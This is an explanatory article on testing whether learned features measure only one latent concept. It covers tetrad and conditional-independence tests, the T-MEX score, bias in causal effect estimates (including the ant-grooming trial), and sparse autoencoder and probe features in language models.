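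*A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes some of these conditions. The original constraint can fail when relations are curved. Suppose H has a standard normal distribution, two scores equal H + H² plus noise, and the other two equal H plus noise. The three products of covariances are 3, 1 and 1, so the test wrongly rejects a single latent cause. The generalized test transforms two of the scores so that they respond to H in the same way as a third. If there is only one latent cause, these three scores must have the same average at every value of the fourth.

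In *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) replace covariances with second derivatives of the data's log probability density. These form a matrix whose rank gives the number of latent variables needed to explain the dependence between two groups of indicators. This holds for some curved relations, such as X = exp(H + noise), and approximately when noise is low or the curvature is moderate. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) study latent variables with only a few possible values, such as whether a student has mastered a skill. They prove that, under certain conditions, the data alone determine the measurement graph, apart from the names of the latent variables.

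### Why one learned feature is not enough

A tetrad test needs covariances among four indicators, so it can't be run on a single feature. Training four encoders on the same images provides four indicators but doesn't make the test reliable. The encoders may respond to the same background details or camera noise, in which case their errors are not independent and the constraint can fail even if all four measure only rain. The constraint also holds exactly if all four learn the same mixture of rain and umbrellas, plus independent noise. Passing the test therefore shows that the encoders share one quantity, but not that this quantity is rain.

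Adding three pure indicators of rain from other instruments doesn't help either. Suppose the feature is Z1 + 0.5·Z2, where Z1 is rain, and the indicators depend only on Z1. The feature's covariance with each indicator is proportional to that indicator's weight on Z1, so all three products of covariances are equal and the test doesn't detect the mixing.

The constraint becomes useful when a few noisy labels are available. Let A and B be two people's independent labels of Z1, and let C be a label of Z2. The relevant equality is

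Cov(F, C)·Cov(A, B) = Cov(F, A)·Cov(B, C).

If the label errors are independent of one another and of everything else, they drop out of every covariance. The equality then becomes

Cov(F, Z2)·Var(Z1) = Cov(F, Z1)·Cov(Z1, Z2),

which holds exactly when F and Z2 have no partial correlation given the *true* value of Z1. For example, let Z1 and Z2 have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. If F = Z1, both sides are 0.8. If F = Z1 + 0.5·Z2, they are 1.3 and 1.12, so the mixing shows however noisy the labels are, given enough data.

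This version still assumes linear relations. With more latent variables, each one that has to be held fixed needs two labels of its own. The labels must also come from people whose answers were not used to train the encoder. Otherwise, the feature may have learned an annotator's mistakes, and its errors would not be independent of that annotator's labels.

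## What the verdict says about causal estimates

Researchers often want to use a learned feature in a calculation in place of a variable they can't observe. One common calculation is estimating the average treatment effect (ATE), the mean change in an outcome caused by changing a treatment. Yao and colleagues call a set of features causally valid for a calculation if using them instead of the true variables gives the same answer. Exclusive features can fail this requirement and mixed ones can meet it, depending on the variable's role.

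### Which features can replace the true variable

A confounder W is a common cause of the treatment T and the outcome Y. If W is the only one, we can remove its influence by comparing cases with the same W and then averaging over all values of W:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = E_W[E(Y | W, T = t)],

where do(T = t) means that someone sets the treatment to t. Let the feature be F = h(W), where h is invertible. Each value of F then corresponds to exactly one value of W, so the cases that share a value of F are the same cases that share a value of W. Every group has the same average outcome and the same size as before, so the answer doesn't change. The scale of F doesn't matter because F only sorts cases into groups.

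An instrument I affects the treatment, is independent of any hidden confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. An example is a lottery that decides who gets a place on a training course. Let Y = βT + g, where g contains the hidden confounders and other noise. For a feature F = h(I),

Cov(Y, F) = β·Cov(T, F) + Cov(g, F) = β·Cov(T, F),

because g is independent of I. Dividing by Cov(T, F) gives the effect β. Yao and colleagues present this result for invertible features, but the derivation needs only a correlation between F and T. F can even contain independent noise, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

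For a treatment or an outcome, the scale does matter. If Y = aT + e, and the two features are α1·T and α2·Y, the slope of the second on the first is

(α2/α1)·a.

If the true effect is 2, the treatment feature is on five times the true scale, and the outcome feature is on half the true scale, the estimate is 0.2. The sign can also be wrong. In the linear simulation, raising Z1 by 1 raises Z4 by 1, but Model A's feature is close to −Z1, so using it as the treatment would give an effect of −1. Labels can fix the scale. Invertible transformations don't change mutual information, so it could be reported instead, but it measures the strength of a dependence, not the size of an effect.

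Exclusivity is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid causal estimate. For example, the features W1 + W2 and W1 − W2 each mix the confounders W1 and W2, but together they determine both exactly. Adjusting for both features gives the right estimate, although T-MEX would count two extra arrows unless the claim is about the pair as a block. Adjusting for only one would generally leave some confounding.

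*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) also treats validity as a property of a set of features, and notes that many subsets can be valid. Its pipeline turns texts into a long list of features and selects those that predict the treatment, adding features until the treatment is independent of the rest given the selected ones. This test checks whether the selected set is as good as the full list, and that set can include a mixed feature. The full list must itself be valid, which may not be true if people wrote the texts after the treatment.

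### The effect of Z4 on Z5

Yao and colleagues used the linear simulation to estimate the effect of Z4 on Z5. In this simulation, Z4 = Z1 + e4 and Z5 = Z1 + Z4 + e5, so the true effect is 1 and Z1 is a confounder.

Without any adjustment, the slope of Z5 on Z4 is Cov(Z4, Z5)/Var(Z4) = 3/2 = 1.5. In a linear regression that also includes a feature F, it becomes

[Cov(Z4, Z5)·Var(F) − Cov(Z4, F)·Cov(Z5, F)] / [Var(Z4)·Var(F) − Cov(Z4, F)²].

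Model A's feature is approximately −Z1, which has a variance of 1 and covariances of −1 with Z4 and −2 with Z5. The estimate is (3 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 1, which is correct.

Model C adds 0.2·Z2 − 0.1·Z3 to this feature. Written in terms of Z1 and the noise terms, it is

C = −0.8·Z1 + 0.1·(e2 − e3 + e4 + e5).

The feature's variance is 0.68, and its covariances with Z4 and Z5 are −0.7 and −1.4. The estimate is therefore (2.04 − 0.98)/(1.36 − 0.49) ≈ 1.22, so the adjustment removes only a little over half of the confounding.

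The main cause is that Z2 and Z3 are descendants of the outcome Z5, so Model C's feature contains e5, the outcome's own noise. Among cases with the same value of C, those with higher e5 also have higher Z1 on average, because something must offset e5 to keep C the same. A higher Z1 also raises Z4, so high values of Z5 go with high values of Z4 for a reason other than Z4's effect on Z5. The treatment's noise, e4, enters the feature in the same way and adds to the bias. If the term 0.1·(e2 − e3 + e4 + e5) had been unrelated noise of the same size, the estimate would have been only 1.06.

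If the published R² values come from straight-line fits, they imply an estimate of about 0.88 for Model B, the undertrained encoder. The absolute biases of the three models would then be about 0, 0.12 and 0.22, in the same order as their mean T-MEX scores. Yao and colleagues describe a strong correlation between score and bias, but they show the biases only in a plot, with a scale that runs to about 0.2.

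That correlation comes from 150 datasets but only three encoders. The same encoder's score varies between datasets mostly because of chance in the tests. For example, Model A's feature was just as good for adjustment in the six datasets where it scored 1 as in the other 44.

### Harmless mixing and harmful exclusivity

The same regression formula gives the estimate for any other feature. The table assumes error-free tests and the claim that the feature measures only Z1.

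| Feature used for adjustment | T-MEX | Estimated effect (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −Z1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Z1³ | 0 | 1.29 |
| Z1 + independent noise with unit variance | 0 | 1.33 |
| Z1² | 0 | 1.50 |
| −Z1 + 0.5·Z2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Z1 + 0.2·Z4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| −Z1 + 0.005·Z2 − 0.005·Z3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| −Z1 + 0.2·Z2 − 0.1·Z3 (Model C) | 2 | 1.22 |
| Z1 + 0.2·Z2 − 0.1·Z3 | 2 | 0.83 |

Three of the exclusive features give worse estimates than Model C. Z1² is useless here because it is uncorrelated with both Z4 and Z5. The noisy feature doesn't measure Z1 precisely enough to remove the confounding. Independent noise is therefore harmful in a feature of a confounder, but not in a feature of an instrument.

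The result for Z1³ contradicts Yao and colleagues' statement that adjusting for Z1 by linear regression is "invariant up to bijective transformations of Z1". Z1³ is such a transformation, yet the estimate is still 1.29. Their derivation applies to comparisons between cases with the same value of the feature. A linear regression makes those comparisons correctly only if the feature is close to a linear function of Z1, as Model A's feature happens to be. With Z1³, a regression flexible enough to learn the curve would bring the estimate back to 1.

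Mixing can be harmless for different reasons. With weights of 0.005, Z2 and Z3 add too little to matter. The feature −Z1 + 0.5·Z2 gives exactly the right estimate because two errors cancel. Controlling for Z1 imperfectly pushes the estimate up, and conditioning on Z2, a consequence of the outcome, pushes it down. The errors wouldn't cancel if the causal coefficients changed, so this result isn't reliable.

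T-MEX can't distinguish these cases from harmful ones, but the result matrix W shows which variables have leaked into the feature. When the feature stands for a confounder, extra arrows from the treatment, the outcome or one of their descendants are the most worrying. The researcher can then estimate the mixing weights and calculate their effect on the causal estimate, as in the table.

### The non-linear simulation

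Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison with non-linear causal relations. Z1 was again a confounder, this time of Z2 and Z3. They adjusted for either an exclusive feature of Z1 or a mixture of Z1 and Z2.

| Feature | Mean T-MEX | Mean absolute bias | Standard deviation of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Mixed | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The mixed feature gave a much larger bias, as expected. But this kind of mixing is especially damaging because the mixed-in variable, Z2, was one of the two variables in the relation being estimated. The feature resembles Z1 + 0.2·Z4 above, which contains part of the treatment. When such a feature is in the regression, the regression attributes some of the treatment's effect to it.

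The exclusive feature's bias is more than five times its standard deviation across datasets, so sampling error can't explain it. T-MEX was 0 in nearly every dataset, so it didn't detect this bias. The bias may come from an adjustment method that was too simple for the non-linear relations. Yao and colleagues don't give the true effect, so it is unclear whether an error of 0.15 is large relative to it.

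### The ant-grooming trial

ISTAnt, the dataset of 44 ant videos, provides a test on real recordings. For each video, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (*Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, 2024) applied one of two types of microparticle, chosen at random, to a worker ant and filmed two nestmates for ten minutes to see how much they groomed it. One treatment had 24 videos and the other had 20. Three observers who didn't know which treatment the ants had received labelled the grooming.

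Because the treatment was random, there is no confounder to adjust for. The effect is simply the difference in grooming between the two groups. A classifier that replaces the human labels biases this difference only if its average error differs between the groups. Cadei and colleagues define the treatment effect bias as

(mean prediction − mean true outcome) in group 1 − (mean prediction − mean true outcome) in group 2.

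If the classifier overstates grooming by five percentage points in both groups, the errors cancel and the bias is 0.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a small bias. Cadei and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of ε can have a bias as large as ε divided by the smaller group's share of the data. With 20 of the 44 videos in the smaller group, an error rate of 5% allows a bias of 11 percentage points. The effect measured from human labels is only about 20 seconds of grooming per ten-minute video, or 3.3 percentage points. In practice, Cadei and colleagues found biases of up to 50% of the effect in either direction, even among classifiers with a balanced accuracy above 95%.

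Yao and colleagues tested whether T-MEX could identify the biased classifiers. They trained 2,400 small classifiers on features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and kept those with more than 80% accuracy. A classifier scored 1 if its predictions depended on the treatment given the true behaviour, and 0 otherwise. The absolute bias tended to be larger among classifiers that scored 1 (Mann–Whitney test, p = 0.0047).

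This p-value could come from a small difference between the groups. The Mann–Whitney test depends on how often a classifier from one group has a larger bias than a classifier from the other, which would be in 50% of pairs if the groups didn't differ. Yao and colleagues don't report the group sizes, but if 1,000 classifiers had passed and 1,000 had failed, a p-value of 0.0047 would mean that the failing classifier had the larger bias in only about 53% of pairs. If 1,900 had passed and 100 had failed, the figure would be about 58%. With so much overlap, the score would be a poor guide to any single classifier's bias.

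The test also treats the classifiers as independent, but they all use the same videos and DINOv2 features, and they come from only 240 configurations, each trained with ten random seeds. If the ten seeds added no separate information, the same difference would have a p-value of about 0.2. The training objective could also explain part of the result. One of the four objectives was designed to make predictions independent of the treatment given the behaviour, so the score could partly indicate which classifiers were trained with it.

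Frames from the same video aren't independent, so a classifier that makes unusual errors in a few videos can appear to depend on the treatment. These errors bias the estimate for the 44 videos, but they are weak evidence of how the classifier would respond to the treatment in new videos.

### Why passing the test doesn't guarantee a correct effect

There is a more basic reason to expect only a weak relation between the score and the bias. Let s be the share of grooming frames that the classifier detects and f the share of other frames that it wrongly labels as grooming. If q is the true share of grooming frames in a group, the classifier reports

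f + (s − f)·q.

If the predictions are independent of the treatment given the true behaviour, s and f are the same in both groups, and the estimated effect is s − f times the true effect. An imperfect classifier therefore shrinks the estimate, which is the same rescaling problem as before.

In the following example, grooming occupies 20% of the frames in group 1 and 40% in group 2, a true difference of 20 percentage points:

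| Classifier | s (group 1, group 2) | f (group 1, group 2) | Reported grooming | Estimated difference | Correct T-MEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 24%, 38% | 14 points | 0 |
| Unequal error rates | 80%, 85% | 5%, 10% | 20%, 40% | 20 points | 1 |

The classifier that should get a perfect score underestimates the effect by 30%. The one that should fail estimates it exactly because, although its errors differ between the groups, its false alarms and missed frames balance within each group.

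Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, call this balance conditional calibration. A predictor is conditionally calibrated if its average prediction equals the average outcome at every combination of the treatment and any adjustment variables. They prove that such a predictor gives a valid estimate whenever the true outcomes would. In a randomised trial, a simple comparison of the two groups requires calibration only within each group.

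They also study a condition called causal lifting, under which an encoder's features carry no information about the treatment or the adjustment variables once the outcome is known. This extends the independence that Yao and colleagues tested on ISTAnt. The condition is meant to help a predictor trained on one experiment work on another. The theorem also assumes that the features respond to the outcome in the same way in both experiments and that the predictor estimates the outcome as well as the features allow.

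Even with these assumptions, the last step of the proof holds only if the recording determines the outcome completely, because it takes the average prediction among cases with outcome y to be y. If grooming frames get an average predicted probability of 0.8 and other frames get 0.1, the predicted effect is again 70% of the true one. The theorem is therefore a good approximation only when the behaviour is easy to see and few frames are ambiguous.

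The experiments suggest that the condition is still useful when a model has to transfer to a new experiment. Cadei and colleagues filmed 44 new videos with different treatments and poorer lighting, trained classifiers on them, and estimated the effect in ISTAnt without using any of its labels. Ordinary training consistently underestimated the effect. Their method reweights the training data so that the outcome is uncorrelated with the treatment and other experimental settings. They counted an estimate as acceptable if its confidence interval overlapped the one from human labels by at least a third. Of the four methods tested, only theirs met this standard with all five pretrained encoders.

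An experiment with coloured handwritten digits allowed more control. The treatment was the colour of the pen, and the outcome was the value of the digit. The treatment raised the outcome by 1.5 in the training data but had no effect in the first two new populations in the table.

| Population | Bias with ordinary training | Bias with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.00 | 0.10 |
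| No effect, small change in conditions | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| No effect, large change in conditions | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Non-linear effect, small change in conditions | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Non-linear effect, large change in conditions | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Ordinary training carried much of the old effect over to populations that didn't have it. Reweighting greatly reduced this error when conditions changed a little, helped less when they changed a lot, and slightly worsened the estimate when they didn't change. Cadei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify calibration or causal lifting in a new experiment without labelling some of its data.

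### Using the labels to check the estimate directly

If some labels are available, a researcher can estimate the treatment effect bias directly. In the 2024 study, Cadei and colleagues measured it on 1,000 validation frames and found a rank correlation of 0.56 with the bias on the full dataset. Balanced accuracy on the same frames had a correlation of −0.42. In the most realistic setting, the classifier with the lowest validation bias underestimated the effect by 11%, compared with 18% for the one with the highest accuracy. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) calls choosing a model by validation bias "reasonable (albeit not perfect)".

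Yao and colleagues object that it requires a validation set that closely represents the whole trial, while T-MEX can tolerate some selection bias. This is a real advantage when, for example, annotators have labelled extra grooming frames because grooming is rare. But the same labels can also provide separate estimates of s and f for each group, and these tolerate the same kind of selection. The researcher can then run the classifier on all the frames and solve for the true share of grooming in each group:

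q = (reported share − f)/(s − f).

For the classifier with the same error rates in both groups, this gives (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 20% and (0.38 − 0.10)/0.70 = 40%, which recovers the difference of 20 points. The correction also works when the error rates differ between the groups, so a classifier that fails T-MEX can still produce a valid estimate. The corrected estimate is imprecise when s is close to f or few videos are labelled, and its confidence interval must account for the uncertainty in both error rates.

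## Testing features inside language models

Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out which concepts these numbers represent, and often conclude that they have found "the honesty feature" or "the science feature". Such a name claims that the feature measures only that concept. As with the rain detector, this claim is hard to test because concepts in text are correlated. For example, a text about a funeral is usually also sad.

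### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier. Researchers label texts by whether they contain a concept and record the model's activations on each text. The feature is a weighted sum of those activations, fitted to predict the label.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of features f, and its decoder rebuilds h from f. A common version minimises

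‖h − decoder(f)‖² + λ·Σ|fi|,

where the second term keeps most features at zero for any given text. Each feature has a decoder direction, a vector that the decoder adds to the rebuilt activations in proportion to the feature's value. People name the features afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate them most or by asking another language model to describe those texts.

Neither method ensures that a feature measures only one concept. A probe learns anything that predicts its label, including correlated concepts. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) point out that a related method for image models often finds similar directions for "beard" and "necktie", because both are common in photographs of men. For autoencoders, researchers usually accept a feature's name if it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*,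 note that scores on this test can be high even for random structure.

### A test with two correlated concepts

To apply the conditional-independence test, a researcher treats the labelled concepts as the latent variables and one feature as the measurement:

1. Choose a list of concepts and label each text for all of them.
2. Run the model and record the feature. It has a value for every token (a word or part of a word), so the researcher has to reduce these to one number per text, such as the maximum.
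3. For each concept, test whether the feature still depends on it among texts with the same labels for every other concept.
4. Compare the arrows found with the arrows claimed.

Concept labels usually take only a few values, so the third step can compare texts within groups, which avoids the impossibility theorem of Shah and Peters. The researcher can shuffle the tested concept's labels within each group many times and check whether the dependence is unusually strong under the original labels compared with the shuffled ones. If the texts are independent, this controls false positives for any distribution of the feature.

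Suppose we have 1,000 labelled sentences, and science sentences are usually positive in tone. Two features are active in the following numbers of sentences:

| Sentences | Number | Feature A active | Feature B active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, positive | 400 | 80 (20%) | 120 (30%) |
| Science, not positive | 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| Other topic, positive | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Other topic, not positive | 400 | 0 | 0 |

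Both features activate only on sentences about science, so anyone reading them could reasonably name both "science". B has the higher correlation with science, 0.39 compared with 0.33 for A, so a researcher choosing by correlation would choose B.

Tone makes no difference to A once the topic is fixed, but B is three times as likely to be active in a positive science sentence as in one that isn't positive. If the claim is that each feature measures only science, A should score 0 on T-MEX and B should score 1.

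### What makes the test difficult

Nobody appears to have published a T-MEX score for a language model's features. Yao and colleagues tested the score on simulations and ant videos. Language models would be harder to test for several reasons.

No list of concepts is complete, and a missing concept can create false arrows or hide mixing. Absorption shows how this could happen. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) explains that a feature that seems to represent one concept can fail to activate when that concept is plainly present, because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a science feature might not activate for physics. If "physics" is on the list, the test can find the extra arrow. If it isn't, the missing activation may look like random noise.

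Labels can also be wrong, because researchers often use a language model to label large collections of text. Its mistakes add noise, and they may match the feature's own mistakes, for example if both treat any technical word as a sign of science.

Most autoencoder features are also zero for most texts, which leaves little data to compare. If B were ten times rarer, it would be active in about 12 of the 400 positive science sentences and one of the 100 others. The first rate would still be three times the second, but a test on 1,000 sentences would usually miss the difference.

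Finally, there are thousands of features. One published autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, has 32,768 features for a single layer. Testing each against four concepts takes 131,072 tests, and the Bonferroni-Holm correction would then start at a threshold of about 0.0000004. The table gives the rough number of sentences, in the same proportions as above, needed for an 80% chance of detecting B's dependence on tone:

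| Feature | One test at the 5% level | Corrected for 131,072 tests |
|---|---|---|
| B (active in 30% and 10%) | 410 | 2,000 |
| Ten times rarer (3% and 1%) | 5,300 | 26,000 |

If the researcher used labels to select equal numbers of positive and other science sentences, a single test of the rarer feature would need about 1,500 sentences instead of 5,300. The researcher could also test only the few features that someone has named, after choosing them on separate texts. Having far more features than labelled texts also distorts ordinary scores, because the best match among thousands of features can score high by chance, as Joshi and colleagues found in their stress tests.

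### Tests that hold other features fixed

Two studies have used conditional independence to select autoencoder features, but both hold the other *features* fixed, while T-MEX holds the other *concepts* fixed.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features of Pythia-70M that carry information about whether a film review is positive. The method gives every feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations as the real feature but carries no extra information about the label. A classifier then uses both sets, and a real feature counts as a discovery if its weight exceeds its knockoff's by a threshold chosen to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%.

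Using 4,096 sentences, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active features. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. But rejection doesn't show that a feature is noise. If two features both measured sentiment perfectly, neither would add anything to the other, so the method could reject either one. The method could also select a feature that responds to something correlated with sentiment, such as the film's genre, if no other feature captured the genre equally well.

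The 10% guarantee is also doubtful here. It requires the knockoffs to have the same joint distribution as the real features, but Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, which almost never produces the exact zeros that are common in real autoencoder features.

*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* tests whether a treatment is independent of the remaining features once the selected ones are known. One experiment used 18,331 newsgroup posts and a simulated treatment with a true effect of 2. The topic of a post affected both the treatment and the outcome. The table shows the average error of the estimate when the researchers matched treated and untreated posts with similar features:

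| Topic that confounds the estimate | No adjustment | All 128 features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.153 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Religion | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.039 |

Selection let the researchers keep far more of the data. For computing, they could match 15% of the treated posts, compared with 0.3% when they used all the features. But selection made the estimate for religion worse. In a version with three topic categories, the procedure selected between 22 and 109 features per run across ten runs. The researchers suggest that many features encode the same topic and that the procedure picks different ones each time. A feature's selection is therefore poor evidence that it measures the topic, and even weaker evidence that it measures only the topic.

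### How well features separate known concepts

The closest published work to an exclusivity test is *From Isolation to Entanglement*, by Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025). They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from grammar rules, so they knew the true value of four concepts in each sentence: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They repeated some training sentences to control how strongly a pair of values, such as "positive" and "science", was correlated.

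Researchers trained probes and several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Google's larger Gemma-2-2B. Probes matched the concepts best until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9, although the probes' scores began to fall once it passed 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of texts, kept a steady score even when two values always occurred together.

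The autoencoders scored high on DCI disentanglement, which suggests that most features predicted only one concept. Their completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. A classifier generally kept improving until it had about ten features. This splitting is another reason not to treat Enkhbayar's rejected features as noise.

The high disentanglement scores may be inflated, because Joshi and colleagues found that DCI can overrate mixed features when there are many more features than variables. However, the models' raw activations scored lower, even though they also contain many more numbers than there are concepts. The autoencoders therefore probably did separate the concepts to some extent.

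These sentences would suit T-MEX well. The four concepts have 48 possible combinations, so the test set has about 21 sentences for each, and the grammar can generate more. The labels contain no human or model errors. Word choice would still vary within each combination, but if the grammar chose words at random given the four labels, that variation would act as independent noise.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

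Mueller and colleagues then tested the features by steering, which means changing a feature inside the model and observing the effect. For each concept value, they took the feature most correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed.

They defined selectivity as the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in all the values of *other* concepts. The averages were:

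| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A ReLU autoencoder sets negative values to zero, and a Top-K autoencoder keeps only the k largest values. For a positive-sentiment feature, where the unrelated values are eight values of other concepts, a selectivity of 0.29 would mean that the average unrelated value moved about 43% as much as the intended one. A selectivity of 0.84 would mean about 15%.

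Raising the correlation in the autoencoder's training data from 0.1 to 0.9 had no consistent effect, so this correlation can't be the main cause of the poor selectivity. However, the language models learned from natural text and may already have linked the concepts.

Each feature affected several concepts on its own, not through interactions between features. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98.

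Other benchmarks use interventions in a similar way. RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity. For example, an intervention might aim to change the country a model associates with a city without changing the language it associates with that city. According to Mueller and colleagues, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark evaluates one concept at a time, so it can show that an intervention works but not what else the intervention changes. They also report that autoencoders generally do worse on such benchmarks than simple supervised methods such as probes.

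A researcher can also intervene on the text by rewriting a sentence so that only its tone changes, then checking whether the feature changes. This tests the same causal arrow as T-MEX. Such a rewrite holds every other concept fixed, including those nobody listed, but in practice it is hard to change a sentence's tone without changing anything else.

### What a feature reads and what it drives

A feature *reads* a concept if its value depends on whether the concept is in the text. It *drives* a concept if changing the feature changes that concept in the model's output. T-MEX tests what a feature reads, while steering experiments test what it drives. In an autoencoder, the encoder determines what a feature reads, while the decoder direction and the rest of the model determine what it drives, so the two can easily differ.

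Feature A provides an example. Let S be 1 for a science sentence and P be 1 for a positive one, and suppose the model's activations are

h = S·a + P·b,

where a and b are perpendicular directions of equal length. If A were the autoencoder's only feature, the decoder direction that rebuilds h most accurately (along with a constant) would be

Cov(h, A)/Var(A) ≈ 0.56·a + 0.33·b.

Feature A responds only to science, but steering with it would move the activations 60% as far along the tone direction as along the science direction, a ratio equal to the correlation between the two concepts. The decoder uses A to rebuild part of the tone because nothing else in the autoencoder does. If a second feature tracked tone exactly, A's best decoder direction would contain only the science direction. Chanin and colleagues (2025) studied how correlated features distort narrow autoencoders, which have too few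 features for the concepts in the data.

Bal describes a more extreme difference in a toy model that compresses 32 quantities into eight dimensions. The model sometimes stores two quantities as exact opposites along one direction. An autoencoder feature can't have a negative value, so it can be active only when the first quantity is present. But pushing the activations backwards along the same direction produces the second quantity, which the feature never detects.

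Researchers often match a feature to a concept by the angle between their directions, ignoring the sign. In Bal's toy model, a well-trained autoencoder had close matches for 22 quantities, but two of the matched features were never active when their quantity was present. In a badly trained autoencoder, this was true of 17 out of 22. Bal also tested 83 concepts on GPT-2. Only seven had a close match, and one of the matched features was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

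A feature can also track a concept without affecting the model's output. Suppose two numbers inside a model are equal for every natural text, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it doesn't affect the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use this example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* and prove a general version. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across natural texts, data from those texts can't determine even the sign of its effect without further assumptions about the model.

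They propose calculating the effect from the model itself. If an intervention changes the activations H by Δ(H), and F is the output, its approximate effect is

E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where the gradient ∇F shows how quickly the output changes in each direction. One backward pass through the model gives this gradient for each text.

Guo and colleagues tested the formula on autoencoders for GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. The gradient matched the effects of small steering changes almost exactly. For features chosen by a standard importance test, the median effect was 3–5% as large as a probe's coefficient implied. When they switched off single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where this had any effect, while the probe did so in 17–35%.

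The last comparison makes the probe look worse than it is, because guessing would be right half the time. The probe used only the last token of each text, where many features were never active. For these features it predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong answer. But the gradient was also better at choosing features, identifying the one with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 cases, compared with three for the importance test and one for the probe coefficient.

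The approximation failed for most features at five times their highest observed value. Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity at a similar strength, so their results may not apply to weaker steering. Guo and colleagues measured only the effect on the correct answer, so their results show how strongly a feature affects the output but not how many concepts it affects.

### How strong a claim the evidence allows

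In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues argue that many interpretability papers make stronger causal claims than their evidence allows. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

- **Association:** do certain activations occur together with refusals to answer?
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations make refusals more common?
- **Counterfactual:** for this particular prompt, would a different activation have led to a refusal?

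A probe can predict refusals even if the model doesn't use the same information to decide whether to refuse, and steering can cause refusals even if the model normally refuses by a different route. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. They call these mismatches "potential" because words such as "encodes" don't have one agreed meaning.

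They propose that researchers state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that define it, and the alternative explanations the data can't rule out. For a science feature, researchers would say whether their claim is about what activates the feature or what the feature affects, and list the other concepts they tested.

Nanda and colleagues (2025) are more pragmatic and would judge interpretability methods by their success on measurable tasks chosen to represent a real goal. On this view, if a feature detects dangerous requests reliably, it matters little whether it also responds to something else. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real task, and they cite evidence that probes built on autoencoder features fail when the data change.

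This matters when the share of positive sentences changes. In the example, B detects 26% of the original science sentences and A detects 20%, with no false alarms from either, so a pragmatist would choose B. In a collection where only a fifth of the science sentences are positive, A still detects 20%, but B detects only 14%.
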